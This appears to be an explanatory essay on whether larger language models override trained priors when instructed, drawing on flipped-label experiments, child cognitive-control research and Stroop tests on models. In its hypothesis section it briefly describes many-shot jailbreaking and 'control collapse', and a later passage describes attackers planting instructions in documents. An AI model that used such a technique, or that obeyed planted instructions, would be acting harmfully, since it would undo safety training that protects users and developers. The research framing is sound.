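# How larger language models come to follow instructions over their training, and what that means for alignment

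## What does it mean for an instruction to override a prior?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on an enormous body of writing gives it strong tendencies, such as answering "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland or labelling a warm film review "positive". Sometimes a user's prompt calls for an output that those tendencies disfavour. In many experiments, larger models produce such outputs more readily than smaller ones. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, because a model that departs from its trained tendencies on request is easier to correct but may also be easier to corrupt.

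### From training to prompt

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. These adjustments make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but often fails to do what someone asks. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), a paper on why chatbots remain open to manipulation, notes that the original GPT-3 often responded to a direct factual question by repeating it or generating variations on it.

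Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. One common form is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on human ratings. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests during post-training; base models show no particular inclination to do so.

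The prompt is the text the model receives as input. Companies that build products on a model usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. An instruction states in words what the output should be, while a demonstration, or shot, gives one worked example of an input and its output. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt. Despite the name, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the effect ends with the prompt.

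Scale means a model's size in parameters, so 0.8B stands for 800 million and 27B for 27 billion. Comparisons across sizes are clearest within one family of models that share a training recipe. Models from different years are much harder to compare because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from size alone.

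Before a model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers in this area usually compare the logarithms of these probabilities. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain, and more negative the less likely it is. Suppose a model has read a film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. The natural logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3, so "positive" leads by about 2.2.

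That lead measures the model's prior, which is what it tends to output because of its training, absent a contrary instruction. An instruction overrides the prior when the model produces the instructed output even though the prior favours another. Here the prompt would have to shift the balance by more than 2.2 towards "negative". A smaller shift would show up in the log-probabilities but leave the printed answer unchanged.

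### One review, two prompts

Suppose a user gives a model a film review whose writer loved every minute and has already booked to see the film again. Before the review, the user puts an instruction that *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) used in its experiments: "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment." Another line limits the answer to one word, positive or negative. The model has overridden its prior if it answers "negative" and ignored the instruction if it answers "positive".

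On a single review there is nothing in between, at least in print. Partly following appears over a whole set of reviews, when the model reverses some labels and leaves others alone. To measure it, Farajidizaji and Raina first asked each model for the true sentiment and kept the items it got right. They then asked for the opposite and counted how many of those same items still came back with the true label. The resulting share is the instruction-following failure rate:

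failure rate = items answered with the true label under both instructions ÷ items answered with the true label under the ordinary instruction

On 1,066 review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, the rate was 93.57% for the 0.8B model of the Qwen3.5 family, 49.92% for the 9B model and 8.63% for the 27B model. These are reasonable examples of ignoring the instruction, partly following it and overriding the prior. The 9B figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, so the model did far better with some wordings than with others.

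The failure rate includes only items the model can already solve, because otherwise a misreading can be mistaken for disobedience. If the model misreads our glowing review as a complaint and then reverses its verdict as instructed, it prints "positive", which a naive count would record as disobedience. For the 27B model, the naive count gives 14.04%, well above the failure rate of 8.63%.

A flipped-label test replaces the instruction with examples. The user gives the model sixteen other reviews, each with the wrong label, so that praise is labeled "negative" and complaints are labeled "positive". The glowing review comes last, with its label left blank. The claim that override depends on scale goes back to a version of this test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023), which used sixteen demonstrations for each label.

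Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score means that the model followed the flipped demonstrations. If a model normally labels 90% of reviews correctly and still scores close to 90% after seeing these demonstrations, it has ignored them. A perfect reversal would lower its score to 10%. A score of about 50% means that the demonstrations have cancelled the prior but the model has not adopted the reversed rule. Wei and colleagues used the word "override" only for scores well below 50%, which only their larger models reached.

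*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) illustrates an awkward case, in which the examples in a prompt conflict with both the user's instruction and the model's training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters, correctly labelled 90.4% of a set of film-review sentences when given no examples. After eight examples with flipped labels, it gave the reversed label 52.6% of the time, even though the prompt still included an ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment.

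The two prompts call for the same output, but failure means something different in each. The instruction makes clear what the user wants, whereas sixteen mislabelled reviews might reflect either a rule of reversal or a careless annotator, so a model that keeps labelling praise as positive hasn't disobeyed an instruction. With the demonstrations, the model also has to work out the rule before it can apply it. Instruction tuning made the models of Wei and colleagues less likely to follow flipped labels, which is some evidence that training can affect the ability to follow instructions and the ability to learn a rule from examples differently.

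### Three things called a prior

Researchers use the word "prior", or some near relation of it, for at least three different things.

One kind of prior is a factual association, such as the link between Poland and Warsaw. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as "the capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Here the larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its rate of memorised answers was +0.53, where zero would mean no relation. This is partly because some of the small models didn't know the facts. None of the Pythia models up to 2.8B could name the authors in the test, even without a false statement. But the correlation was still +0.48 for world capitals, where models of 1.4B and above recalled at least 85% of the answers.

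On facts, the trend seems to run opposite to the one for film reviews, but the two may not contradict each other. The prompt about Poland states a falsehood and then asks a question, without telling the model to say London, so "Warsaw" may well be the better answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) illustrates this with a document that names David Nutter as the director of a film which the model's training attributes to Gus Trikonis. The correct answer is Nutter if the question begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". *Task Matters* (2025) reports that such conflicts have little effect on tasks that need hardly any stored knowledge but do substantial damage on tasks that need a lot. Wording can outweigh other factors. Fouilhé and colleagues changed one model's rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points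 just by rephrasing the question.

A task habit, by contrast, is the tendency to do the usual job with a familiar kind of input, such as reporting a review's real sentiment, picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, or returning a sum rather than twice the sum. An instruction to break the habit doesn't dispute any fact. A model can identify the right option and still give it after the user has asked for a wrong one. The film-review example involves a task habit, as does most of the evidence that override grows with scale.

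Developers also instil dispositions after pretraining. These include refusing to help with a weapon, but many are minor habits, such as using bullet points or adding comments to computer code. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests such habits with 1,012 questions that call for things like code without comments or text with deliberate flaws. It calls the problem "cognitive inertia". Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to do better overall. On the English questions, the 30B reasoning version scored 49.21 and the 235B one 54.22. But greater scale did not always help models override a habit, even among habits from the same stage of training. The 235B model scored 79.67 on code without comments but only 5.93 on a type called question correction, where the 30B model scored 11.11.

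With refusals, whether an override counts as success depends on the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers may override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the difference with two requests. A model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse, but a request for help with a bomb should run into a hard limit. Override is good behaviour in the first case and a safety failure in the second, which a developer may have trained the model extensively to prevent. Nobody trains a model to protect its sentiment labels in that way. A curve that shows larger models more readily reversing the sentiment labels on film reviews is therefore weak grounds for predicting what they will do with refusals, or with facts such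 as the capital of Poland.

### The hypothesis

The central hypothesis is that instructions override priors more as models get larger, and that this increase makes models both easier to steer and easier to manipulate. These are three separate claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

The first claim is that the trend exists: within a family of models, on items that all of them can solve, the larger ones should more often give the output requested in the prompt when the prior favours another. Override rates that stayed flat or fell with size in several families would be evidence against this. So would a trend that vanished when the wording changed, or one that came entirely from small models failing to parse the prompt. An isolated reversal would not be enough to refute it. The 4B Qwen3.5 model had a lower failure rate on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews (36.83%)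 than the 9B model, but failure rates still clearly fall with size overall. The results on facts don't refute the claim either, because a false statement alone contains no request. They do rule out a looser version, that larger models simply give more weight to whatever the prompt contains.

The second claim is that the trend helps the people who are entitled to steer the model. This doesn't follow from the first, since few people need a model to label film reviews backwards. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour that the builders have disallowed. The paper also describes how the claim could fail through "control collapse", in which the prompts and training that used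 to suppress some misbehaviour stop working or become brittle as models grow more capable and more autonomous. The claim would also fail, less visibly, if larger models reversed labels in a test but kept their defaults when a developer had good reason to change them.

The third claim is that attackers also benefit from this ability. Many-shot jailbreaking is the standard example. As *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes it, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering questions that the real model's safety training teaches it to refuse. This resembles a flipped-label test, with refusals in place of sentiment labels. *The Alignment Problem in Context* argues that the ability and the vulnerability are fundamentally linked, because if in-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning, a few pages of prompt can undo what post-training put in. The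 paper concedes that the link might be contingent and disappear above some model size, but in 2023 it found no compelling evidence of that.

If larger models resisted manipulation better but stayed just as easy for their users to steer, that would be evidence of such a break. If steerability and vulnerability to manipulation instead rose together, that would not be enough to show that they share a mechanism, because many abilities improve with size. A more direct test is to try to separate the two in training. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that a 3B model kept its steered behaviour under adversarial prompts better than two baselines fine-tuned on the same steering data, even though one of those baselines had responded more strongly to steering without an attack. This is a result from one small model, and the attacks aimed to switch off a concept the developers had switched on, which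 is quite different from extracting a forbidden answer. The same separation for refusals in much larger models would be strong evidence against the view that users and attackers rely on a single ability.

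## What does research on children's self-control predict, and do models behave that way?

For most of a century, psychologists have studied how people override habits, often in children, who get much better at it between the ages of three and seven. They call this ability to follow a current goal despite habit or distraction cognitive control. If larger models resemble older children in their cognitive control, findings about children should help predict how larger models will respond to instructions and who will benefit from the models' greater control.

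### Three tasks

In the dimensional change card sort, a test for preschoolers, a child sorts picture cards into two trays. One tray shows a blue rabbit and the other a red boat. The child's cards show red rabbits and blue boats, so every card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. The child first sorts several cards by colour. The experimenter then says that the colour game is over and explains the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat. Most 3-year-olds keep sorting by colour, whereas most 5-year-olds switch to shape. Children tend to switch on nearly every card or on none.

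The experimenter keeps repeating the rule, so forgetting it doesn't explain this. In *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them* (1996), Zelazo, Frye and Rapus asked 3-year-olds who were still sorting by colour where the rabbits went in the shape game. Most answered correctly, but then put a red rabbit with the red boat when they were handed one.

In the day-night task, from *The Relationship between Cognition and Action* (Gerstadt, Hong and Diamond, 1994), children say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun. Among 160 children aged three and a half to seven, those under five found this hard and the oldest found it easy. Another 80 children learned to say the same words to two abstract designs, and even the youngest did well. Both versions require children to remember two rules, but only the sun and moon pictures have a habitual answer, so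 the habit must account for much of the difficulty.

The Stroop task, introduced in 1935, sets up a similar conflict for people who can read. They name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. The word and the ink match on congruent trials ("red" in red ink) and conflict on incongruent trials ("red" in blue ink). Adults rarely get incongruent trials wrong, but they answer them more slowly. Schoolchildren don't make many errors either. In *The development of cognitive control in children with chromosome 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, a study of ages 7 to 14, the typically developing children scored so close to the maximum on incongruent trials that accuracy didn't rise with age. Researchers can use response times to compare people, but language models have no direct equivalent.

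### A goal competing with a habit

One influential explanation is that such tasks make two processes compete. In 1990 Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built a small neural network that performed the Stroop task, with one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours. The reading pathway had stronger connections because the network had practised reading more, so it would normally respond "red" to the word "red" printed in blue ink. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, describe how an additional set of units in the network made control possible by representing the current task, strengthening the colour-naming pathway and suppressing the reading one.

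In its simplest form, the idea is that the instructed answer wins when

g > h

where h is the habit's lead over the instructed answer and g is the support that the current goal adds. In the film-review example, h was about 2.2. Someone can get better at overriding a habit because g has grown or because h has shrunk, and accuracy on a single task won't reveal which.

Yuko Munakata, a developmental psychologist, ties habits and current goals to different kinds of memory. Habits are latent, meaning that practice stores them as lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The current goal is active, meaning that it is held in the ongoing firing of neurons, particularly in the prefrontal cortex, which matures late. *Active versus Latent Representations* (Morton and Munakata, 2002) used this idea to simulate card sorting, and reproduced both the failure to switch and the gap between knowing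 the rule and using it. Even a weakly held rule is enough to answer where rabbits go in the shape game, because the question doesn't involve colour. But when a child has to sort a red rabbit, colour and shape conflict, and the rule is too weak to override the habit of sorting by colour. In *All Together Now* (2001), Munakata and Yerys asked children questions that mentioned both features, and the children answered about as poorly as they sorted.

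A language model is roughly similar, in that training makes lasting changes to its parameters, while a prompt changes only its activations.

Other psychologists put more weight on h, the strength of the habit. *A Review of Intentional and Cognitive Control in Autism* describes a proposal by Crone and colleagues that younger children form stronger links between a stimulus and a response, and that these links carry over when the same stimulus returns. On that view, older children may just have weaker habits to overcome, without holding goals any more firmly. The review leaves the cause of the age differences open. The disagreement matters for models because training on more text seems unlikely to weaken a model's habits, so any improvement with scale would have to come from g, the strength of the goal.

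### From outside signals to self-direction

*Developing Cognitive Control* (Munakata, Snyder and Chatham, 2012) describes three transitions in childhood. Children become able to overcome a habit in response to an outside signal, such as the experimenter announcing the shape game. They also shift from dealing with conflicts as they arise to preparing for them. And they come to decide for themselves when control is needed. Munakata and colleagues attribute all three transitions to goals that become more active and more abstract with age.

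Psychologists call control reactive when it corrects a response after interference has appeared, and proactive when a goal held in mind beforehand prevents the interference. Proactive control relies on sustained prefrontal activity and, according to *Capturing the Developmental Changes in Cognitive Control Engagement in Chinese Preschoolers*, uses more metabolic energy.

*Neural Oscillatory Markers of Voluntary Task Switching* (Chevalier and Frick, 2025) illustrates self-direction with the example of cleaning up a room. A young child needs an explicit instruction to start, and an older one may respond to a glare from a parent. An even older child who has been playing for a while and knows that dinner is near may start without any prompt. Starting unprompted takes more than obedience, because the child has to keep track of what has happened and work out what should come next.

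The transitions overlap. Chevalier and Frick recorded electrical brain activity in 25 children aged 5–6, 27 aged 9–10 and 25 adults as they played a game of sorting toys by colour or by shape. They had no cue for which to use, but had to use both about equally often and in an unpredictable order. In the 1.5 seconds before each toy appeared, both children and adults showed signs of choosing a task and preparing to move, though the children's pattern differed from the adults'. Five-year-olds can therefore direct themselves to some extent and prepare as they do so, at least in a game whose overall goal an adult has set.

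For AI alignment, the most important distinction is between control in response to a signal and control that people direct themselves. A child who can switch rules on request can do so for a parent who wants the toys put away or for an older brother who wants them thrown downstairs. Being able to switch doesn't involve judging whether the person asking should be giving instructions.

If larger models gain only signal-driven control, they should become easier for developers, users and attackers alike to steer. Protection against attackers would have to come from something else, such as a ranking of whose instructions take priority or values that a model applies without being prompted. This prediction applies an account of children well beyond its original purpose, and it depends on larger models having signal-driven control at all.

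### Failing the rule or failing the test

A child may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as misunderstanding the question. Developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines whether such demands hurt small language models more than large ones.

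They tested 13 base models of 1B to 70B parameters from five families, giving each problem in a less demanding and a more demanding form. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding form, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. For word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, either directly or after asking the model what was likely to come next. On number puzzles, the model either chose among fixed answers or wrote its own.

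Hu and Frank call the difference in performance between the two forms the demand gap. Larger models had smaller gaps on the number puzzles, the grammar questions and word prediction, but in the Pythia family the gaps stayed fairly flat as the models grew. Longer training had a similar effect to larger size. In snapshots of a single 7B model, abilities showed up earlier in training on the less demanding tests.

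These results make the evidence on override harder to interpret. Classifying a review and then returning the opposite sentiment takes one more step than just classifying it, so it is harder even for a model with no habit of giving the usual answer. Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate doesn't separate trouble with that step from trouble overcoming the habit, so some of the improvement with size may reflect a general ability to handle complicated requests. A control like the abstract designs in the day-night study would help separate the two explanations. Models could be given an equally complicated instruction with no habit to overcome, such as one that maps sentiments to arbitrary symbols.

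Larger models had no such advantage on one kind of problem. Hu and Frank used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answers. The small ones slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one, but they favoured other answers much more strongly. This is a case of h growing with scale, since a model must be capable enough to work out the tempting answer before it can choose it. It isn't a failure to follow instructions, because nobody had told the models to resist the intuitive answer.

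### Stroop and flanker tests on models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models with 0.36B to 141B parameters. In their Stroop task, a colour label replaced the ink, and the model had to name the label while ignoring the word. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and label matched (congruent trials) to 55.5% when they differed (incongruent trials). In the human study that supplied the trials, it fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Most of the models' errors came from answering with the distracting word, which they did on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

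Two of their other tasks also test control. In the flanker task, the participant reports the symbol in the middle of a row and ignores its neighbours. In go/no-go, the participant responds to one colour and withholds the response to another.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models of 27B or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: rise in errors under conflict | .051 | .371 | .094 |
| Flanker: rise in errors under conflict | .059 | .125 | .159 |
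| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | .214 | .254 | .000 |

On the Stroop task, the models' excess over people was .320 in the full set and .043 in the large models. This fits the hypothesis, but nine models is a small sample. The 95% interval around .043 runs from −.031 to .142, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable slope for size across the whole set. The flanker results don't support a benefit from size either, though the average for all models is misleading because a model that guesses on every trial performs no worse when the symbols conflict. Among the 18 models that could do the task when the symbols agreed, the excess over people was .319.

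Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do the Stroop task with real colours. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 of them on 2,220 trials of Stroop and flanker tasks. Accuracy was reliably lower when the information conflicted on every standard task, although some models guessed throughout and others were nearly perfect. Some of the best models, including GPT-4o, resolved the standard conflicts but had trouble with the harder "squared" versions.

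The squared Stroop task gives the model a target word in colour and two possible answers, which are also coloured words. The model must choose the answer whose meaning matches the target's colour. If the target is the word "red" in blue, the right answer is the word "blue", which might appear in red. The wrong answer might be the word "red" in blue, an exact copy of the target.

A later version of the work, by Wang and colleagues, tested 47 models on 4,410 items, including photographs with misleading labels. Under conflict, average accuracy fell from .852 to .567 on the standard tasks and from .634 to .297 on the squared tasks. Guessing between two options gives about .5, so a score of .297 means that something biased the models towards the wrong answer.

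How strongly models were drawn to the wrong answer depended on their size. On the squared tasks, small models scored about .5, or chance, on both kinds of trial, apparently because they couldn't understand the task. Larger models scored above chance when the cues agreed and below chance when they conflicted, because they processed the image well enough for the conflicting cues to mislead them but not well enough to answer correctly.

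Wang and colleagues compare this with experiments that force people to answer after a set time. In the first 200 milliseconds, people can't really engage with the task. By about 400 milliseconds they show strong interference, and with more time they mostly resolve it. On the standard tasks, larger models reached a similar stage at which conflict had little effect on them, but even the largest did not fully recover on the squared tasks.

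The dip below chance isn't convincing evidence for Wang and colleagues' view that the models are processing the conflict rather than using a shortcut, because a shortcut could produce the same dip. A model that always picked the answer most like the target would get the example above wrong every time. The theory is also hard to refute, since both a fall and a rise in accuracy with scale can count as stages on the same curve. It would be more persuasive if it predicted the model size at which accuracy on a new task would start to recover.

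Intervening inside a model provides better evidence that it responds to conflict. People tend to do better on an incongruent trial if the previous trial was also incongruent. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 of 13 models, and the exception was probably already close to the maximum score. Within one 4B model, Hu identified a group of internal features whose activity varied with conflict. Removing them significantly increased Stroop errors but barely affected congruent trials. A 4B model is small by current standards, so this kind of response to conflict doesn't require a very large model.

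A model that does well on short inputs can still fail on long ones. Neuroscience News reports on a Stroop study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words. *AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus news release on the research, says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop task in an image but got three of ten colours wrong. The model had received the image alone, with no instruction to name the colours, so its errors are not good evidence that it behaves like the 3-year-old who knows the new rule but sorts by the old one. Both models are also out of date. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could do the test flawlessly by writing and running code, which gives the user the right answer but avoids the conflict the test is meant to create.

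### Card sorting gives a different kind of failure

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which is harder than the preschool version because nobody announces the rule. The participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns after each one whether the choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Eight models of 7B to 72B got between 12% and 52% of the cards right, depending on the prompt. Healthy adults get about 77%.

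Three-year-olds fail by continuing to follow the old rule, but these models seldom made that mistake. Errors that followed the old rule made up at most 10% of their answers, compared with 12% for the adults. Other errors made up 39% to 81% of the models' answers, compared with 9% for the adults. According to de Langis and colleagues, the models rarely learned a rule well enough to persist with it. This is a failure to work out what the task requires, rather than a failure to act on a known rule.

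Memory was not the obstacle, since the same models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people typically manage seven. Performance on the memory-span tasks also rose with parameter count. Explicit advice helped some of the models. With instructions adapted from the human version, the 8B and 70B Llama models both scored 31%. When the prompt spelled out a strategy (keep the rule after "correct", try another after "incorrect"), the 70B model scored 50% and the 8B model scored 28%. The two Qwen2 models also scored almost the same without the advice, and the larger one gained more from it. The Gemma models didn't follow this pattern, and the margins of error are up to ten percentage points. Still, the Llama and Qwen2 results suggest that scale can help a model act on a rule in the prompt without making it much better at discovering the rule for itself.

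On the flanker task, de Langis and colleagues found that models got 40–60% of the conflict trials right, compared with 93–96% for people. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. An 8B Llama model scored 47% and its reasoning variant 91%, while reasoning raised a 32B Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. People can resolve a conflict by taking more time, and extra reasoning is arguably closer to that than extra parameters are. Reasoning helped little on card sorting, where the models often wrote thousands of tokens without reaching an answer.

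More recent models do much better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave their own version of the card-sorting test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the text version, the best models matched or exceeded a group of 11 people. Cards shown as images were harder, and the weaker models sometimes returned to a rule that feedback had already ruled out, as a young child might, or stopped following a rule they had found. The poor text results in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* come mostly from open models from 2024, so they are a bad guide to current ones.

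### How far the comparison with children goes

Developers train each model size separately, so a 70B model doesn't grow out of a 7B one the way an adult grows out of a child. Hu and Frank use size only as a practical stand-in for the resources that help a model cope with task demands, and they don't claim that a small Llama-2 model corresponds to a young child or the largest one to an adult. Wang and colleagues use size as a stand-in for thinking time. It is hard to see how size could correspond both to years of development and to milliseconds of processing. Snapshots of one model during training would be closer to a growing child, but none of the Stroop or card-sorting studies above used them.

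Larger models develop both stronger habits and stronger control, much as children do. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) shows that Stroop interference appears as children learn to read, peaks around the second or third year of school, and then declines even though their reading continues to improve. In the terms used earlier, h grows first and g later overtakes it. In language models the two may grow in any order, and override becomes more common only where g grows faster. In both the coat puzzle and the squared Stroop task, the habit seems to have grown first. A larger model may therefore override a prior less often than a smaller one because its prior is stronger, even if its control is no weaker.

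The tasks involve different kinds of habit. In the preschool card sort, the child forms the habit within minutes by sorting a few cards under the old rule. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a prompt whose early examples follow one rule and whose later instruction gives another. The day-night task is a better match for the film reviews, because the child already associates the sun with "day" before the task begins.

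The original Stroop task depends on people reading words more automatically than they name colours. In the text version by Hou and colleagues, the distracting word and the colour label are both text, so the model has to select one of two written words. That may test attention to the right part of the prompt more than the ability to overcome a trained habit. Some other experiments give a familiar word a new meaning, so the model has to follow a rule that conflicts with a real habit. Even with images, models aren't always better at reading. Wang and colleagues found that 35 of 47 models were better at reading a label laid over a photograph than at naming the object beneath it, but 37 of 43 were about equally good at words and colours.

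"Cognitive control" may also not be a single ability in models. Hou and colleagues tested whether grouping tasks by abilities such as cognitive control and working memory helped predict how an unfamiliar family of models would score. The grouping gave no reliable advantage, since about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. A single general dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, and a model's position on it correlated strongly with the logarithm of its size (r = .797). A large model that does well on Stroop may therefore just be better at most things, so its Stroop score is weak evidence about how it will respond to an instruction to reverse its labels.

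Developing self-control late may benefit children in a way that has no clear counterpart in models. In computer simulations, a neural network learned 16 concepts whose features were spread over three channels, much as knowledge of a piano includes how it looks, what people call it and how to play it. A control signal could specify which channel to answer in, which required the network to suppress features that were true of the object but irrelevant to the task. The network learned faster when this demand began only after a period of producing every feature, and the delay didn't damage the concepts it learned. One explanation is that it is easier to learn which features belong together when they are all active at once.

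Evidence from children fits this order. In a common matching task, a child picks which of two items goes best with a third, either because it is the same kind of thing or because it occurs with the third. A meta-analysis found that children know the concepts before they can change their choice to suit the instruction, and that this ability improves greatly between the ages of three and six.

The order in children, knowledge first and control second, only superficially resembles pretraining followed by post-training. A model already has to adapt to context during pretraining, because it predicts each word from the text before it. Control can also develop before post-training, since the models Wei and colleagues tested followed flipped labels more readily without instruction tuning.

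Finally, the experimenter was the only source of instructions in these experiments, so they can't test the prediction that control serves whoever gives the signal. The distracting word in a Stroop task is irrelevant text, not a rival instruction. Ignoring it shows that a model can keep to one goal despite distraction, which would help against some attacks, such as stray material placed in a document to pull the model off its task. But an attacker can also write that material as an instruction. The model then has to choose between two goals, and its ability to keep to one helps only if it chooses the right one.

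## Do larger models learn from examples that contradict their training?

The psychological tests leave it unclear whether larger models are better at acting against habits they acquired in training. Flipped-label tests measure this more directly, because every demonstration in the prompt contradicts a habit from pretraining, such as calling praise "positive".

### The original experiment

Wei and colleagues tested models on seven classification tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions by type, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. They left question sorting out of the flipped-label test because it has six labels and the test needs two.

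Wei and colleagues tested five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 in all, followed by one test item, drawn from 100 per dataset. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and scored the answers against the true labels.

To score well below 50%, a model has to recognise the true category and then give the opposite label. A model that couldn't tell the categories apart would at worst guess, and so score about 50%.

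Text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, most clearly overrode its training. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct demonstrations to 22.5% when every label was flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models changed far less, and often stayed at or above 50% even when every label in the prompt was wrong. Each average is based on about 600 test items, so the sampling error is roughly two percentage points, too small to explain these gaps.

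The results are less conclusive about size. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by counting every GPT-3 model as "small", which makes the claim that only large models override their training partly true by definition. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers also had to assume how those ranked by size. The cleanest evidence comes from only three models, the 8B, 62B and 540B versions of PaLM, which shared their training data and procedure.

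### Labels that mean nothing

A model can fail the flipped-label test because it doesn't learn the reversed rule from the demonstrations, or because it learns the rule but still follows its prior. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Nothing in pretraining links bad reviews to "foo", so a model can do this task only by learning from the demonstrations. The abstract designs in the day-night study served the same purpose. In the terms used earlier, h is close to zero and only g matters.

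Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels became meaningless, and additional demonstrations helped the large models more. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance, while PaLM-540B scored well above it. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task with almost no language, where the model had to classify a list of 16 numbers after seeing example lists on either side of an unstated threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

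Larger models therefore do better on the flipped-label test only partly because they are better at learning rules of any kind. Models almost always did better with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels, and the difference shows how much the prior hurt their performance. On easier tasks, such as film reviews, even small models could learn "foo" and "bar" from a few demonstrations, so their failure to reverse "positive" and "negative" seems to be a real failure to override the prior.

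### What post-training changes

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two shows the effect of that tuning. With meaningless labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model of any size scored below chance. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning from demonstrations, but it strengthened the prior even more. This is probably because the tuning data uses labels in their ordinary sense, which rewards a model for taking "positive" to mean positive.

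Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, shows a milder version of the same effect. Krishna Kumar found that after eight flipped film reviews, the base version was 37.4% accurate and the instruction-tuned version was 47.4% accurate. On a second set of film reviews, the base version scored 41.1% and the instruction-tuned version 48.4%.

Other kinds of post-training can have the opposite effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), by several of the researchers behind the original experiment, describes training models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This training restored the ability to follow flipped labels at every model size, even though it included no flipped labels. The symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels much more often than chance on three datasets, while the instruction-tuned models did so on none.

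We also can't assume that all instruction-tuned models resemble Flan-PaLM. In the original paper, text-davinci-002 showed the strongest override, and it belongs to the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. This example is a little uncertain, though, because Jerry Wei and Denny Zhou's post on Google's research blog attributes the 22.5% to code-davinci-002, a Codex model.

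### Do the labels matter at all?

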